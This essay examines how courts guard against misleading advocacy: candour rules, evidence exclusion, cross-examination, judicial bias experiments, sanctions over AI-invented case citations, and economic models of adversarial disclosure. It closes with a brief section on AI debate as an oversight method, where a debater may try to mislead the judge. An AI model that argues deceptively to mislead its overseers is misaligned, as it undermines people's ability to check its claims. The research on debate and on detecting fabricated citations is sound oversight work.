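A moot court judge has less to base a decision on than a debate judge, who compares teams that have answered each other. Moot court judges usually score each speaker's performance. Under the World Human Rights Moot Court Competition's *Instructions to Judges* (2021), a speaker can get up to 100 marks in the knockout rounds, all for oral presentation. Teams may depart from their written arguments without penalty, and judges use those arguments only as a guide to what the speakers might say.

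Kritchevsky thinks that many judges aren't well placed to assess the law either. Some are students only a year or two ahead of the speakers. Others are trial lawyers, who may score the flair that works on a jury above the quieter manner that suits an appeal. Judges who haven't studied the problem tend to reward poise and cleverness instead of sound legal argument, and their feedback may only praise a student's eye contact.

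A judge's questions should expose a speaker who has style but no argument, as they often do in a real appeal. But some moot court judges use questions to trick or bully students, and even real judges tend to be more aggressive in moot court than in their own courts. Kritchevsky says that students who expect this stop taking questions at face value, so hostile questioning encourages the glib replies that Kozinski complained about.

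Kritchevsky draws on her own coaching and the published complaints of other teachers and judges, so her evidence shows how moot court judging goes wrong but not how often. Hernandez, who defended moot court against Kozinski, wanted organisers to recruit real judges and experienced appeal lawyers. Kritchevsky agrees they would be better, but doubts that a competition with thirty or more schools could find enough of them.

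## How do courts keep advocates from misleading them?

Courts restrict what lawyers may say, filter the evidence, let opponents question witnesses, and have rules about how to reach a decision. They use these safeguards in addition to the judge's own alertness because a trial judge who believes a false claim may send someone to prison. The stakes are lower in moot court, where a judge who rewards a glib answer gives a prize to the wrong student.

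### What lawyers may say

Under Rule 3.3 of the Model Rules, a lawyer's duty of candour covers evidence as well as the lawyer's own statements, so a lawyer may not offer testimony they know is false. Under the Kansas Courts' version, *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, a lawyer who later learns that a witness they called lied about something important must correct the falsehood, if necessary by telling the court.

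Court rules require lawyers to be more open about the law than about the facts. If a tenant sues over a broken stair, the landlord's lawyer must disclose a binding decision against landlords that the tenant's lawyer has missed, but can usually keep quiet about a neighbour who saw the broken stair. Lawyers must volunteer unhelpful facts only when the other side is absent, because the judge then depends entirely on one lawyer for the facts, as *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains.

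A lawyer who suspects, but does not know, that a client is lying can often still present the testimony. According to the D.C. Bar, an advocate "does not vouch for the evidence", and the court has to decide how much weight to give it. A lawyer who personally asserts a fact must know it is true or believe so after a reasonably diligent inquiry. But advocates tend to become convinced of their own side, so an honest lawyer can repeat a doubtful claim without breaking this rule.

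Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also applies to careless lawyers. By signing a court filing, a lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments aren't frivolous, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will have. The judge can fine a lawyer who breaks the rule or make them pay the opponent's legal fees. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the claim. This gets rid of some bad claims with little effort, but it also lets a lawyer try one and drop it if the other side objects.

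### Filtering the evidence

Before a civil trial in an American federal court, each side must name the witnesses and documents it may use, hand over relevant documents that the opponent requests, and provide written reports from the experts it has hired. In criminal cases, prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant. These rules help because the opponent can't challenge a document without seeing it, but they rely on whoever holds the document to produce it.

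Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, judges can also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. In a lawsuit over a faulty heater, for example, twenty photographs of a burned child would prove little more than one and might make jurors want to punish somebody. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, the rule favours admitting evidence when the balance is close.

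Expert opinion must pass a further test under Rule 702, since jurors may not recognise bad science. The side calling an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help, the opinion rests on enough data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment spelled out the "more likely than not" standard because some judges had been leaving these questions to the jury. It also aimed to stop experts overstating their conclusions. For example, a firearms examiner might be able to show that the marks on a bullet resemble those left by the suspect's gun, but have no basis for saying that no other gun could have made them.

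Witnesses testify under oath, and a lie about something important is perjury. Prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges, partly because they must prove that the witness was lying and not just mistaken.

### Can judges ignore what they have heard?

Judges usually decide what evidence to exclude while the jury is out of the room. When there is no jury, the same judge may have to read a document, exclude it, and then decide the case as if they had never seen it.

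Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested whether judges can disregard information that the law requires them to ignore. They gave invented cases to 265 American judges at five conferences. For each case, some judges saw only the admissible facts, and others also saw the information they were supposed to ignore. Where judges had to rule on whether to admit that information, the last column of the table counts only those who excluded it.

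| Information to ignore | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Claimant's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Claimant's private admission to his lawyer that undermined his case | Found for the claimant | 56% | 29% |
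| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49% | 20% |
| Claimant's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Information prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a search | Thought the police had grounds to search | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused a request for a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 18% | 21% |

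The two settlement demands are the most convincing evidence that judges can't ignore information at will. A judge might deliberately use the private admission to defeat a dishonest claim, but it's hard to see why a judge would think justice required a smaller award because the claimant had asked for less.

The sexual-assault result is also hard to dismiss. Judges who excluded the sexual history presumably thought it less relevant than those who admitted it, yet they convicted far less often than judges who never saw it. The evidence from the other cases is weaker because the difference in fraud convictions was only marginally significant and about a dozen judges in each group decided the sentencing case.

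Judges did seem able to ignore the search results and the confession. The finding about the search is surprising because *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) reports strong hindsight bias in another test. Judges read about a prisoner's appeal, learned one of three outcomes, and said which of the three they would have thought most likely. Of those told that the appeal court had upheld the original ruling, 82 per cent chose that outcome, compared with 40 and 28 per cent in the two groups told of other outcomes.

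Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges were more careful about the search and the confession because appeal courts examine such decisions closely. They also wonder whether judges use a rule of thumb for searches, such as distrusting a police officer who claims to have smelled drugs. Neither explanation is established, and the experiment could have missed a real effect, since it had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a 20-point difference in the search case.

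They recommend that one judge handle settlement talks and disputes about evidence while another decides the case. This seems sensible, since a judge who never learns of the $10 million demand doesn't have to ignore it. Jury trials already separate these jobs, but jurors sometimes hear inadmissible evidence by accident, and the judge then tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, found that this instruction doesn't eliminate the evidence's effect on verdicts. Explaining why the evidence is inadmissible may help. When one side objected to evidence and the judge admitted it anyway, the dispute drew more attention to it.

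### Cross-examination

After a witness has testified for one side, the other side's lawyer can ask leading questions, which suggest their own answers. Suppose the landlord testifies that he didn't know about the broken stair until a tenant, Mrs Ellis, fell on 9 March. Her lawyer has an email from a week earlier, and might ask:

1. "You read the emails your tenants send you about repairs?"
2. "You received this one on 2 March?"
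3. "It says that the third stair is broken?"
4. "And you answered, 'I'll send someone'?"
5. "Mrs Ellis fell on that stair seven days later?"

The landlord can't easily deny any of this with the email in front of him. The first question makes it harder for him to claim later that he never saw it. The lawyer then stops, because asking why the landlord told the court something different would invite him to explain. The landlord's own lawyer can ask for that explanation afterwards, so if the email was about a different building, the judge will find out.

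Experiments on memory suggest that cross-examination can make witnesses less accurate, although John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In a study reported in 2003, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took five- and six-year-olds to a police station and later questioned them about the visit in the style of a cross-examination. The children changed many of their answers, including correct ones. In a small experiment by Tim Valentine and Katie Maras in 2011, adults who had watched a film of a theft also became less accurate under cross-examination.

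These experiments suggest that a witness who changes their story may have been right the first time. They don't show that cross-examination fails against liars, because these witnesses were trying to be truthful. They also don't show that it makes verdicts worse, since a judge may discount an answer given under pressure. The questioners put pressure on the witnesses' memories without confronting them with a document, and cross-examination is probably most reliable when the lawyer has a record to compare with the testimony.

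Cross-examination can work badly with experts, because the lawyer may know much less about the subject than the witness. Opposing experts may also testify days apart, so neither has to answer the other directly. Australian courts pioneered an alternative called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", which English courts also allow. The experts usually meet first and list where they agree and disagree. They then testify together in a discussion led by the judge, and can question each other.

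Judges who have heard experts testify together, with a list of the points they disagree on, have generally liked the practice. An expert may be less willing to exaggerate beside a colleague who would notice, and the list lets the court concentrate on the real disagreement. But judges' satisfaction doesn't show that they reach the right answer more often. The more confident expert may dominate the discussion, and a mistake that both experts make won't appear on the list. A good test would randomly assign mock judges to hear the experts together or separately on technical questions with known answers.

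### Reaching a decision

Unlike a policy debate team, a criminal defendant can leave every argument unanswered and still win, because the prosecution carries the burden of proof.

A simple calculation shows why the standard of proof is higher in criminal trials. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, and suppose that convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Convicting then does less expected harm than acquitting when

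k(1 − p) < p, or p > k/(k + 1).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which matches the usual civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but a high standard gives some protection against a persuasive case with little evidence behind it.

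That protection depends on the judge or jury estimating p sensibly. Guthrie and colleagues describe a problem they gave to federal magistrate judges, about a barrel that fell on a passer-by outside a warehouse. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel falls 90 per cent of the time and a properly secured one falls 1 per cent of the time. The probability that carelessness caused the accident is therefore

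(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083.

About 40 per cent of the judges correctly put the probability of carelessness between 0 and 25 per cent, but about as many put it above 75 per cent. Doctors have done worse on a similar medical problem. Still, a lawyer who kept repeating the 90 per cent figure could have misled many of these judges without saying anything false.

A lawyer can even influence a judge with an argument that the judge rejects. In another test with magistrate judges, the defendant asked the court to dismiss a serious injury claim because it was supposedly worth less than the $75,000 minimum for a federal case. Almost every judge who ruled on the request saw that this was wrong. Yet these judges awarded an average of $882,000, while judges who never saw the request awarded $1,249,000. The $75,000 figure seems to have acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later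 estimates towards it.

If an advocate's number skews a court's decision, the opponent may not be able to fix this by proposing a different number. Rachlinski and his co-authors say on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that such counter-anchors don't work because people tend to focus on one of the numbers they have heard. They think well-designed sentencing guidelines can limit the effect.

Guthrie and colleagues also gave three short puzzles to Florida trial judges, 252 of whom answered them all. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most judges said the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The judges who said ten cents estimated, on average, that 91 per cent of their colleagues would get the puzzle right. Across all three puzzles, the 252 judges averaged 1.23 correct answers, between the averages for students at Michigan and Harvard.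 The results show that experienced judges can be very confident in a quick wrong answer, though puzzles at a conference are weak evidence of how carefully judges decide real cases.

Guthrie and colleagues recommend giving judges more time and having them write reasons more often. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that Chinese judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less biased by irrelevant information about the defendant. Making judges wait and think had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the writing. Having someone else write the reasons made the bias stronger.

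Reasons written after a decision may serve only to defend it. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments in which improper influences swayed Chinese judges, who then used a range of legal techniques to justify the results. A reader might find nothing wrong with such a judgment. Judges also decide many cases without giving detailed reasons, as Katz and Zamir (2025) point out in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*.

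Appeal courts add a second check, usually by a panel of judges, but few cases reach them. Guthrie and colleagues cite figures from around 1990, when parties appealed about 20 per cent of federal district court cases and the appeal courts reversed about 16 per cent of those, or roughly 3 per cent of all cases. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count showing that appeal courts reversed only 30 federal trial verdicts for mistakes about evidence in 1990, when there were about 20,000 trials a year. Appeal courts also can't detect when a settlement demand influenced a trial judge who sincerely tried to ignore it.

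### Citations to cases that don't exist

Many lawyers and people representing themselves have recently tested these safeguards by filing documents that cite cases an AI system invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example, the airline's lawyers couldn't find several cases cited in the claimant's brief and told the judge. The claimant's lawyers had used ChatGPT, and in June 2023 the judge fined them $5,000.

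The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 that December, about 90 per cent of them from that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reported 2,184 by 10 October 2026. By its count, American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

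Penalties vary widely. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment evidently weren't stopping the problem. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another case, in which the court ordered an Alabama attorney to pay more than $55,000 towards the opponent's legal fees and recommended that the state bar find the attorney incompetent to practise. Other lawyers in Charlotin's database paid only about $1,000, and people representing themselves often received just a warning.

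Opponents have reason to check citations because they could lose the lawsuit over an invented case. Judges and their clerks catch some invented cases too, but judges have also relied on them. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that cited nonexistent authorities. The next month Georgia's Supreme Court cancelled a trial court order and suspended the prosecutor in the case from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having relied on invented cases.

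Specialised legal research tools can hallucinate too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests published in 2025 in which they did so at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, though newer tools may do better. It also mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

The database can't show how many invented citations courts have missed. The rising count could mean that more people are using AI carelessly, that opponents are checking more citations, or that judges are more willing to write about the problem. Researchers could estimate how common invented citations are by checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

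Courts could also roughly estimate how many bad filings go unnoticed by comparing two independent checks. Suppose opponents find 60 bad filings in a sample, clerks find 50, and 30 are on both lists. The clerks caught half of the filings that opponents caught. If they also caught half of the rest, there were about 100 bad filings in total. Together the two checks found 80, so about 20 were missed. The true number is probably higher, because the most obvious fakes are likely to appear on both lists.

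An invented case is also one of the easiest falsehoods to catch, since a lawyer can look it up in a minute. To catch a misleading account of a real case, someone has to read the case and perhaps know that area of law. Courts could therefore find nearly all the invented cases and still miss many of the misleading accounts.

### Penalties afterwards and checks at the time

Professional discipline, Rule 11 fines and perjury charges deter people from misleading a court by threatening to punish them later. These threats work best on people with a career to protect, such as a lawyer who will appear before the same judges for years. Someone who represents themselves in a single case has less to lose.

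The chance of getting caught matters too. If a false claim carries a $10,000 fine but only one in twenty offenders gets caught, the expected fine is $500, which may not deter someone with $100,000 at stake in a lawsuit. Penalties also do less to prevent honest mistakes, because a lawyer who doesn't suspect that a case is fake sees no reason to worry about the fine. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that lawyers have kept unwittingly citing invented cases in their filings despite court orders and professional training on the use of AI.

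Exclusion, cross-examination and the burden of proof can work within a single hearing, even if the speaker fears no punishment. Judges can also strike a brief that cites invented cases, as a federal court in Maine did in May 2026, so the party immediately loses the benefit of the brief.

But checks during the hearing often depend on information that the other side had to hand over, and people hand over damaging documents partly because they fear penalties. Mrs Ellis's lawyer could contradict the landlord because she had the email. If he had held the only copy and deleted it, he could probably have answered all her questions without being contradicted.

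## Does a contest between assigned advocates find the truth?

Courtroom rules remove some false claims, but an adversarial court still relies on the parties to find the facts and choose which to mention. Neither tries to give the judge a balanced picture. Economists have studied when two one-sided accounts together give a complete one, and a few experiments have compared partisan lawyers with neutral ones.

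### When each side reveals what the other hides

In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed disputes in which the parties can hide facts but can't forge them. As Beniers, Dur and Swank explain in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003), the outcome depends a lot on how sophisticated the judge is. A sophisticated judge treats silence as a bad sign. If a landlord could easily produce his repair records and doesn't, she infers that they would hurt him. An unsophisticated judge learns only what she is told, so a single party can easily mislead her. She does better when two parties want opposite results, because each has a reason to reveal what the other hides.

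Suppose Mrs Ellis fell on her landlord's broken stair, and six equally important facts can each be proved by a document or photograph. Three help her: she emailed the landlord a week earlier, a neighbour photographed the damage, and another tenant had complained before. The other three help the landlord: the landlord had booked a carpenter, the landlord had put up a warning sign, and Mrs Ellis was on the phone when she fell. If only the landlord spoke, the judge would hear three facts, all in the landlord's favour, whereas the judge hears all six if both sides speak.

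For this to work, whatever the truth is, somebody must want the judge to know it. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica state this as the condition for full disclosure. The condition fails if a fact embarrasses both sides. If Mrs Ellis was illegally subletting the flat and the landlord was taking her rent in cash to avoid tax, neither will mention the arrangement, even if it affects who was responsible for the stair.

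The parties also have to know the facts. Suppose the landlord can afford an investigator and finds each of his three facts with probability 0.9, while Mrs Ellis finds each of hers with probability 0.6. On average, the judge will see 2.7 facts for the landlord (3 × 0.9) and 1.8 for Mrs Ellis (3 × 0.6), although the full evidence is evenly balanced. If each search succeeds or fails independently, the landlord will show more facts in about 66 per cent of such cases and Mrs Ellis in about 7 per cent. The judge will see all six facts in about 16 per cent.

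Unequal searching can also make the wrong side look stronger. If Mrs Ellis had a fourth fact in her favour, she would deserve to win by four facts to three, but the judge would see, on average, only 2.4 facts for her and 2.7 for the landlord.

A judge who knew how well each side could search would be able to correct for some of this. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a helpful document exists or doesn't. If the landlord would benefit from it but doesn't produce it, the probability that it exists falls to

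(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09.

If Mrs Ellis would benefit from it and doesn't produce it, the probability is still about 0.29, because she could easily have missed it. Judges can use this difference by placing the burden of proof on the party more likely to have the evidence. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares arbitrators who investigate for themselves with arbitrators who listen to the two parties. In Shin's model, listening to the parties works better even if the arbitrator would be as well informed as they are on average. But a real judge seldom knows how hard each side has looked for evidence.

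### Why two partisans might search harder

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hire two partisans to look for evidence instead of one neutral investigator. Finding evidence takes work, and the argument applies when an employer can't verify how hard someone searched or what they found, and so has to base that person's pay on the final decision.

Suppose a council may raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. It will change the limit only if it sees evidence for one change and none for the other. Looking for evidence for either change takes £1,000 worth of effort and succeeds half the time.

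The council could hire one investigator and pay her a bonus if the limit changes. If she looks for evidence on both sides, she has a 50% chance of finding it on exactly one side and getting the bonus. Her chance of a bonus is the same if she looks on only one side, so the second search costs her £1,000 of effort for no gain. Paying her when the limit stays the same would be worse, because she could earn the money by doing nothing.

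Now suppose the council hires one advocate for a higher limit and another for a lower one, and pays each £4,000 if the decision goes their way. An advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens 25 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5). The expected payment is therefore £1,000, just enough to cover the effort. More generally, if a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the reward must be at least K/[x(1 − x)].

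This argument is strongest for investigators who care only about money. A scientist or a magistrate on a salary may want to get the answer right, or may worry that a colleague will check the file. Beniers and colleagues also point out that an advocate who learns that the opponent has already found evidence can no longer win outright, and so has little reason to keep searching unless the employer also pays for a draw. Fixing this costs less if the advocates search in turn, because the second one's reward can depend on what the first one found, but the decision then takes longer.

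Partisans also produce different evidence from a neutral investigator. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models a court that relies on the parties as comparing the most favourable evidence from each side, and a neutral investigator as averaging the evidence they find. The parties start with better information, but the investigator is unbiased, and neither method is always more accurate.

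*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes circumstances in which adding an advocate leaves the judge worse off. For example, if producing evidence is expensive, a party may not produce any when it expects the judge to see someone else's evidence anyway.

### What law students did with the evidence

Monroe Freedman, an American expert on legal ethics, wrote in 1970 that partisan lawyers maximise the likelihood that "all relevant facts will be ferreted out". Lind, Thibaut and Walker tested this with 104 first-year law students in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973). The case involved two friends who gambled together. One knocked the other down in a tavern and threw something at him, and the man he had knocked down stabbed him with a piece of glass. The question was whether the stabbing was self-defence.

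The researchers told half the students to act for one of the two men and said that part of their pay depended on the verdict. They told the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and said that the verdict wouldn't affect their pay. Each student had five chances to buy facts with points that they were supposed to save, and each extra fact took more points than the last. The researchers set the share of these facts that helped the student's side at 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The students then chose which facts to show the judge.

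Partisans searched harder when the evidence was against them. When only a quarter of the facts helped their client, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students with the same mix of facts. When the facts were even or favourable, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Partisans also showed the judge almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral students passed on roughly the mix of evidence they had found. The researchers paired the students' choices to see what a judge would have received. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of the evidence favouring one man, and the partisan in a mixed pair represents that man.

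| Evidence the pair found | Shown by two neutral lawyers | Shown by one partisan and one neutral lawyer | Shown by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | about 25–75 | about 33–67 | about 36–64 |

When the evidence was uneven, two partisans made it look closer than it was. A rough calculation shows why. Against a partisan opponent, a partisan with a weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them helpful, while one with a strong case bought only 17, about 13 of them helpful. If each presented only the helpful facts, about 35 per cent of the evidence presented would favour the weaker side, which is close to the actual share.

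A lawyer's extra searching could make a verdict more or less accurate. Suppose the first few witnesses the police find are friends of the victim. A defence lawyer who keeps looking may find other witnesses and correct the imbalance. But if the early evidence was representative, the extra searching makes the stronger case look weaker than it is. Lind and colleagues couldn't say which happens more often in real cases, because no judge decided the case in their experiment.

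The results count somewhat against Freedman's view, since two partisans didn't give the judge more separate facts than two neutral lawyers did. They also count somewhat against Dewatripont and Tirole's assumption about pay, since the neutral students searched reasonably hard even though they gave up points to do so and the verdict couldn't earn them anything. But they were students doing a short exercise, and a neutral investigator with hundreds of similar files might put in less effort.

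A smaller finding fits the research on role-induced bias. Partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own side. Those who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them were more likely to do this, so they may have mistaken some of these facts for helpful ones.

An earlier experiment by the same three researchers, published in 1972, did involve people acting as judges. Some had first read similar cases that led them to expect an unlawful act. That expectation influenced their verdicts less when two opposing people presented the evidence than when one person presented all of it.

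Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier experiments that compared adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding. In one of them, published in 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues tested which kind of questioning better revealed a fact that one party wanted to hide. Questioning led by the judge revealed it more often when the opponent had no idea what the fact was, but adversarial questioning did better when the opponent had a clue, as Mrs Ellis's lawyer did with the email.

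### How much the lawyer matters

A contest between advocates is a poor way to find the truth if the result depends heavily on who the advocates are. A lawyer's effect on the result is hard to measure, because good lawyers can choose strong cases and wealthy clients can hire good lawyers.

Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied 3,157 murder defendants charged in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005. Since April 1993, a clerk there has initially assigned every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, while judges appoint private lawyers for the other four. The two groups were alike in most respects, including age and criminal record.

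Many defendants later changed lawyers. Only 59 per cent of those assigned to the public defender still had one at their formal arraignment, the hearing where the court puts the charges to them. By then, about 16 per cent of the others also had a public defender. Directly comparing the lawyers they ended up with would be misleading, because defendants with more serious cases may have been more likely to switch.

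Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment. Among those assigned to the public defender, 19.5 per cent received a life sentence, compared with 26.2 per cent of the others, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. But the assignment changed who represented the defendant in only about 44 per cent of cases, so they divided the difference by 0.44. They estimated that having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 15 percentage points.

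After adjusting for the remaining differences between the groups, they estimated that public defenders lowered the chance of a murder conviction by 19 per cent, the chance of a life sentence by 62 per cent, and the expected time in prison by 24 per cent, or about two and a half years. An ordinary statistical comparison, which ignores why people changed lawyers, showed no effect on murder convictions.

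Much of this probably had little to do with speaking well in court. Public defenders' clients were no less likely to be convicted of something, but were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. One likely explanation is that their lawyers more often persuaded them to accept a lesser charge instead of risking a trial.

The private lawyers also had little reason to prepare. The court paid them a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial, and up to $400 for each day in court. The median lawyer in a group of federal murder cases spent 436 hours on preparation. A Philadelphia lawyer who did the same would have earned less than $5 an hour for it. The public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs and could call on their own investigators. Anderson had once worked for the organisation that employs the public defenders, which might have biased the interviews behind this explanation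 but could hardly have affected the clerk's assignments.

The two groups must have included similar proportions of guilty people, so their lawyers changed the outcomes of some cases. The figures don't show which group's verdicts were more accurate. Public defenders may have saved innocent people from murder convictions, won lenient deals for murderers, or both.

A lawyer's experience seems to matter less than this difference in resources and preparation. Anderson and Heaton cite a study of randomly assigned public defenders in Clark County, Nevada, in which each extra year of experience shortened the average sentence by 1.7 per cent. At that rate, a lawyer would need about 18 extra years of experience to match the 31 per cent reduction in Philadelphia.

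The best-known evidence on appeals comes from Kevin McGuire, a political scientist who studied the United States Supreme Court. In 1995 he reported that the side with the more experienced lawyers won more often, whichever party they represented. But the lawyers were not randomly assigned, and experienced advocates may be better at spotting a case they can win.

An initial disadvantage can also grow. *Information gatekeepers* models two opponents who pay for public information to influence a decision. If information becomes more expensive for one of them, that opponent collects less and the other collects more. People in a laboratory test behaved much as the model predicts.

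### The critics and the defenders

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, was the leading American critic of adversarial justice in the mid-twentieth century. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), he complained that lawyers coached witnesses, hid evidence and surprised each other at trial. He compared this to "throwing pepper in the eyes of a surgeon" during an operation. Courts now require the parties to exchange much of their evidence before trial, which makes surprise less of a problem but doesn't stop lawyers from coaching witnesses.

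Marvin Frankel, another federal judge, objected that a skilled cross-examiner can "make a truthful witness look like a liar", according to Fluet and Lanzi (2026) in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*. Even Wigmore, who praised cross-examination highly, admitted that it could make the truth look false.

Fluet and Lanzi built a model to test how much harm this does. Each party may leave out unfavourable evidence, and the opponent's questions sometimes expose the omission but sometimes discredit an honest witness. If nobody questions the witness after the opponent does, the questioning only replaces some mistakes in one party's favour with mistakes in the other's. The parties also have less reason to collect evidence, so decisions get worse overall. If the witness's own lawyer can then question them again, the judge makes fewer mistakes with the evidence available, though the parties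 still have less reason to look for more. Frankel's complaint is therefore most serious when the witness has no chance to explain.

John Langbein, a legal historian, dismissed Wigmore's praise as "nothing more than an article of faith". In 1985 he argued for a system closer to German civil procedure, in which the judge leads the questioning and normally chooses the expert witnesses. Court-appointed experts have less reason to favour one side.

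The usual reply is that a judge who investigates a case may settle on a theory too early and then stop looking. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made this argument in the 1950s, and the 1972 experiment on judges' expectations gives it some support. But Langbein would keep the lawyers. German lawyers still suggest witnesses and ask their own questions, so they can object when the judge has overlooked something.

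Critics have a stronger case when they point to unequal resources. Keith Findley, a law professor who has worked to free wrongly convicted prisoners, points out that the state can usually investigate a crime much more thoroughly than the defendant can. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, present a model in which an adversarial court can always reach a given standard of justice at a lower cost to society. But defendants' wealth limits what they can spend, so poor defendants may get much worse justice. In an inquisitorial system, by contrast, the state can decide how much to spend on every case.

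The parties may also spend money only to cancel out each other's efforts. *Rent-Seeking through Litigation* (Parisi, 2000) analyses this problem. In the simplest model of this kind, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal opponents fighting over $100,000 will then each spend $25,000 and still have a 50 per cent chance of winning. The money isn't wasted if it uncovers useful facts, but the parties would spend just as much on persuasion that uncovered nothing.

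Some defenders of the adversarial system justify it on grounds other than accuracy. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (2013) argues that a defendant's dignity requires a lawyer who takes their side. It contrasts this with the view of law professors in communist Cuba, who thought a defence lawyer should first find out whether the client was guilty and, if so, seek the most suitable punishment. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that people in experiments consistently preferred adversarial procedures, whichever system their own country used. Dignity and this preference are good reasons to give an accused person a lawyer, but they aren't evidence that the lawyer makes the verdict more accurate.

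### What the contest needs

The argument that each side will reveal what the other hides depends most on whether the judge can verify the evidence. Laboratory experiments support this. In Sheth's *Disclosure of information under competition* (2021), people could withhold information but not falsify it. They disclosed more when they had to compete, and the people who relied on them did better. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, also found that competing sellers disclosed more. Buyers needed the extra disclosure because they were sceptical of what sellers left out, but not sceptical enough.

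The benefit disappeared in an experiment by Vaccari and colleagues (2022), in which two opponents knew the truth but could misreport it at a cost. Decision-makers learned no more from both opponents than from one. If the landlord could cheaply forge a carpenter's invoice, hearing Mrs Ellis call it a forgery might not help the judge much in deciding whether to believe it.

The advocates also need similar skill and similar access to the evidence, which makes the contest fair but doesn't make it accurate. If Mrs Ellis and the landlord each had a 60 per cent chance of finding each of their facts, neither would have an advantage. But the judge would see all six facts less than 5 per cent of the time, and in about two-thirds of these balanced cases one side would look stronger by luck. If both chances rose to 90 per cent, the judge would see all six facts 53 per cent of the time. Making the landlord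 share his records would therefore help more than making him use a less skilled investigator.

Finally, the judge must be able to follow the dispute. The stair example assumed that she could count six equally important facts. Suppose instead that two experts disagree about whether a mixed sample contains the defendant's DNA. If she can't assess their methods, she learns from the second expert only that the first may be wrong, and she may believe whichever is more confident. She can judge much better if the advocates can narrow the disagreement to something she can check, such as whether the laboratory tested a clean sample for contamination.

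## What happened when trained debaters stood in for AI systems?

When researchers first wanted to test oversight by debate, no AI system could argue well enough to take part. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed replacing both AI debaters with people. The judge would be a person either way, so these experiments could show whether people can find the truth when a skilled advocate is trying to mislead them.

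Researchers no longer need human debaters for that reason. ESSEC Metalab, a research centre at a French business school, points out that every social scientist now has access to capable AI debaters. Researchers trained models to win debates by self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and people judged AI debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The experiments with human debaters are now mostly of historical interest, but they are still some of the best evidence of how a determined human liar can mislead a judge.

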